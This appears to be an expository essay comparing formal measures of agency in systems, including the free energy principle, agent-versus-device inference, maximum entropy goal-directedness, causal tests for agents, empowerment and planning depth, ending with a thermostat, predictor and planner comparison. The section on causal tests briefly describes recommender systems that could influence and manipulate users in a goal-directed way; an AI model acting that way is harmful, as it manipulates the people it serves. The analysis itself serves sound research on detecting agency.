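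Suppose a machine hands its owner an umbrella every morning. With the utilities in A, this is the best policy for anyone who thinks the chance of rain is at least 10%. We can therefore describe the machine as if it held that belief, although it contains no information about the weather. The theorem excludes some policies, such as carrying an umbrella too torn to keep off any rain. But an observer who can also choose the utilities can make that policy optimal too, by assigning a high enough utility to carrying a torn umbrella.

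This freedom helps explain why active inference can describe so many kinds of behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues write that one could in principle rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm as active inference if it meets the theory's descriptive assumptions. Doing so can make the assumptions of different algorithms easier to compare, but it does not show that a system represents the beliefs and preferences in the description.

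### Does everything with a Markov blanket minimise free energy?

The free energy principle takes this kind of as-if description much further. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, state that we can interpret anything that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state as performing a basic form of Bayesian inference. A system in such a state keeps a stable statistical pattern even though outside influences keep driving it. The argument also requires a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside of the system from the outside statistically:

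P(internal, external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket).

Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. A cell's membrane is the usual example.

The argument has two main steps:

1. In a steady state, some conditions are more common than others. The system's average motion is a drift towards more common, and so less surprising, states, plus a circulating flow that doesn't affect how common each state is.
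2. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If we pair them, each average internal state stands for a distribution over what is outside, which is formally a belief. We can then describe changes inside the system as updates to this belief.

Nothing in these steps requires a brain, or any preference beyond a tendency to be in some states more often than others.

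Critics have found technical problems with both steps. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) shows that different papers define the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and gives a counterexample to the original version of the result. When that version holds, the belief always equals the correct conditional distribution, so the system isn't approximating anything. The critique adds that these problems do not rule out the general idea. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) also discusses criticisms of the blanket condition and of the assumptions about circulating flows.

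In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked whether the principle's conditions hold in some of the simplest systems that could satisfy them, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. A physical boundary was not enough to meet the conditions. They held only for a narrow range of parameters and required a symmetry between system and environment that is unusual in living things.

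A simple linear model of a stone shows why. The air temperature fluctuates at random, the stone's surface follows the air, and its core follows the surface at the same rate. The core touches only the surface, but if the core is colder than the surface, the surface has probably been warming, so the air is probably warmer still. Given the surface temperature, the core and air temperatures have a correlation of −0.58, whereas the correlation would be zero if the surface were a Markov blanket.

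Aguilera and colleagues also object to the use of averages. The average motion of a system in a given blanket state combines many different histories, and in their examples it predicts little about what a system with one particular history will do next. They compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which does not predict how any one animal will act.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept that early versions left out an assumption about which parts of a system can influence each other, and argue that the principle doesn't cover the systems used as counterexamples. They call the derivation on its own "just a theoretical exercise" and say it becomes useful when someone writes down a generative model and builds a system that follows it. Defenders who take this view treat the principle as a way of building models rather than a discovery about cells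 or brains.

In a 2021 paper on the "Markov blanket trick", Raja and colleagues argued that the principle can't apply to some interesting systems because they have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain more dimensions. But the result it relies on allows "soft" blankets, which let some influence through.

The modelling reply is reasonable, but it means that a system's fit to the framework is no evidence that the system has a goal. We also learn less about a system from its blanket as more systems are found to have one. At least one defender of the framework agrees that fitting it doesn't establish a goal. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) write that we can describe evolution as minimising free energy although it lacks an agent's goals, and that people can have goals but the weather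 cannot.

### Agent or device?

If every system can be described as an agent, a more useful question is how much the description helps. Dennett argued that treating something as if it had beliefs and desires is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A device hypothesis describes a system by its responses to inputs, and an agent hypothesis describes it by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If both are equally likely at first,

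P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device hypotheses.

The test used an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the object's goal was one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the object's last move and what was in front of it. The table gives the negative log probability of several paths, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

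| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The result depends on which hypotheses the researcher includes. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device hypotheses scored 64.5 and the agent hypotheses 92.1, where lower is better, but the agent score fell to 30.3 when they allowed agents to change goals. The wall-follower might also have scored better as an agent if avoiding walls had been one of the candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat as a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" is about as simple as the rule that switches the heating on.

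### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure asks how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/N)],

where N is the number of actions and the average E is over the system's actual behaviour. The model policy π_β chooses each action a in situation s with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility. Raising β makes the model policy more consistent in pursuing the goal.

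In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

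A system always scores zero for a goal that it can't affect, so a weather program doesn't count as pursuing sunshine. If the goal is unknown, researchers can take the highest score over a set of possible goals, but the result depends on the set. If it includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the set leaves out the true goal, the score can be misleadingly low.

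The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. If a system can affect a target only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for a goal about that step as for one about the target. And because the average covers only situations the system encounters, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads to different situations.

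### Does behaviour change when its consequences change?

Both of these measures are based on what a system does in its usual environment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose changing the environment instead. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

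In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right succeeds 70% of the time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it now chooses left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
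2. Make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side. If its choice changes again, its policy also depends on how its movements work.
3. Repeat the second step after cutting the connection between the mouse's position and getting cheese. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese.

The test can find goals that designers did not intend. Other researchers had suggested rewarding recommendation systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, to stop the systems from manipulating people. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to records of how users behaved. If recommendations began to sway people differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By this test, the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed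 way, even though its reward came from a predictor.

The result depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer learns. This could be a serious gap, because a fixed policy can still competently pursue a harmful goal. The result also depends on the choice of variables. If the analysis omits the true goal, the procedure labels the variables that lead to it as goals.

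### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control a system has over what it will observe. In *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2025) define it for n steps as

E = max over p(actions) of I(next n actions; observation after n steps),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the system can bring about. Four distinguishable outcomes give 2 bits.

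Empowerment depends on what we assume about the situation. Suppose moving a switch up turns the lamp on in one room and off in another, and moving it down does the reverse. In either room, a person controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of empowerment. If we average over the two rooms before calculating, each switch position leads to light half the time, and empowerment is zero. Chen and Prokopenko therefore distinguish general empowerment from context-dependent empowerment.

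In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose using empowerment to classify agency in AI systems. They borrow the idea from computational psychiatry, where researchers look for the model parameters that would explain a patient's behaviour. Their test is a T-maze like the earlier one, but with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue.

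| Situation | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment | Proposed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in an arm | 1 | 0 bits | Low or zero agency |
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | High agency |

At the start, left and right count as one action because each is equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock. Wilson and colleagues suggest that systems with zero empowerment need only physical constraints, while those with high empowerment need controls that work on their preferences, such as social norms.

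The maze example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The same agent, with the same preferences, can move between all three classes in a single run, so the number depends more on the agent's situation than on its character. An agent that wanted the shock would also have the same empowerment values as one that wanted the cheese, because these are values of potential empowerment, which ignores what the agent wants. Wilson and colleagues note that if they counted only the actions an agent would take, an agent that loves cheese would always have zero empowerment, because its choice is certain.

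The values also depend on how the researchers describe observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent can see its position, so all three actions have different results and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. That would solve the problem in this maze, but researchers would first have to know what those preferences are.

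### Depth of planning

Beni and Friston propose distinguishing kinds of goal-directedness by "temporal thickness", or how far a system's generative model extends into the past and future. Some systems only minimise variational free energy from moment to moment. Others can also compare the outcomes of actions they have not taken, and so minimise expected free energy. Beni and Friston reserve human-like agency for this second group. On this view, a goal is a future state that the system intends, whether or not it comes about.

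This criterion distinguishes the weather from an animal that plans, but it is hard to apply by observing behavior alone. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level without searching through future moves. An observer who saw only its moves might conclude that it plans many steps ahead. Planning far ahead also does not require a goal. The T-maze agent with flat preferences could compare plans of any length and still have no reason to prefer food.

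### A thermostat, a predictor and a planner

To see how these measures differ, suppose that every hour a room is either too cold or too warm, with equal probability. Switching the heater on in a cold room, or off in a warm one, makes the room comfortable an hour later with probability 0.9. The wrong setting does so with probability 0.1.

The thermostat has a fixed rule to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm. The passive predictor reads the temperature and the heater's setting and prints whether the room is likely to be comfortable, but nobody acts on the prediction. The planner contains the same predictor, uses it to compare the heater's two settings, and chooses the one more likely to make the room comfortable. Both predictive models keep learning.

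| Measure | Thermostat | Passive predictor | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the heater's effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-directedness towards comfort | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Probability of being an agent that seeks comfort | 85% | Under 0.01% | 85% |
| Adapts if the heater becomes a cooler | No | No | Yes |
| Empowerment over comfort | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Planning depth | None | None | One hour |

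The third row uses Orseau and colleagues' formulas after 20 hours, with comfort as the only candidate goal. Adding five other goals that fitted the behaviour badly would lower the probability that the thermostat is an agent from 85% to 49%, so its classification is borderline. If the only candidate goal were accurate forecasting, the passive predictor would have a 98% probability of being an agent.

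In the fourth row, the predictor's forecasts change after someone replaces the heater. But they don't depend on what its printouts do to the room, so the predictor fails the causal test. The planner passes only because its model keeps learning. If engineers froze the model, the planner would still plan but would make the wrong choice every hour.

Predictive accuracy therefore can't distinguish the planner from the passive predictor, and the measures based on ordinary behaviour can't distinguish it from the thermostat. The causal test and planning depth identify the planner, but depth doesn't show what it is planning for. A planner with no preference for comfort would have the same depth and empowerment, but it would set the heater at random and its goal-directedness would be zero.
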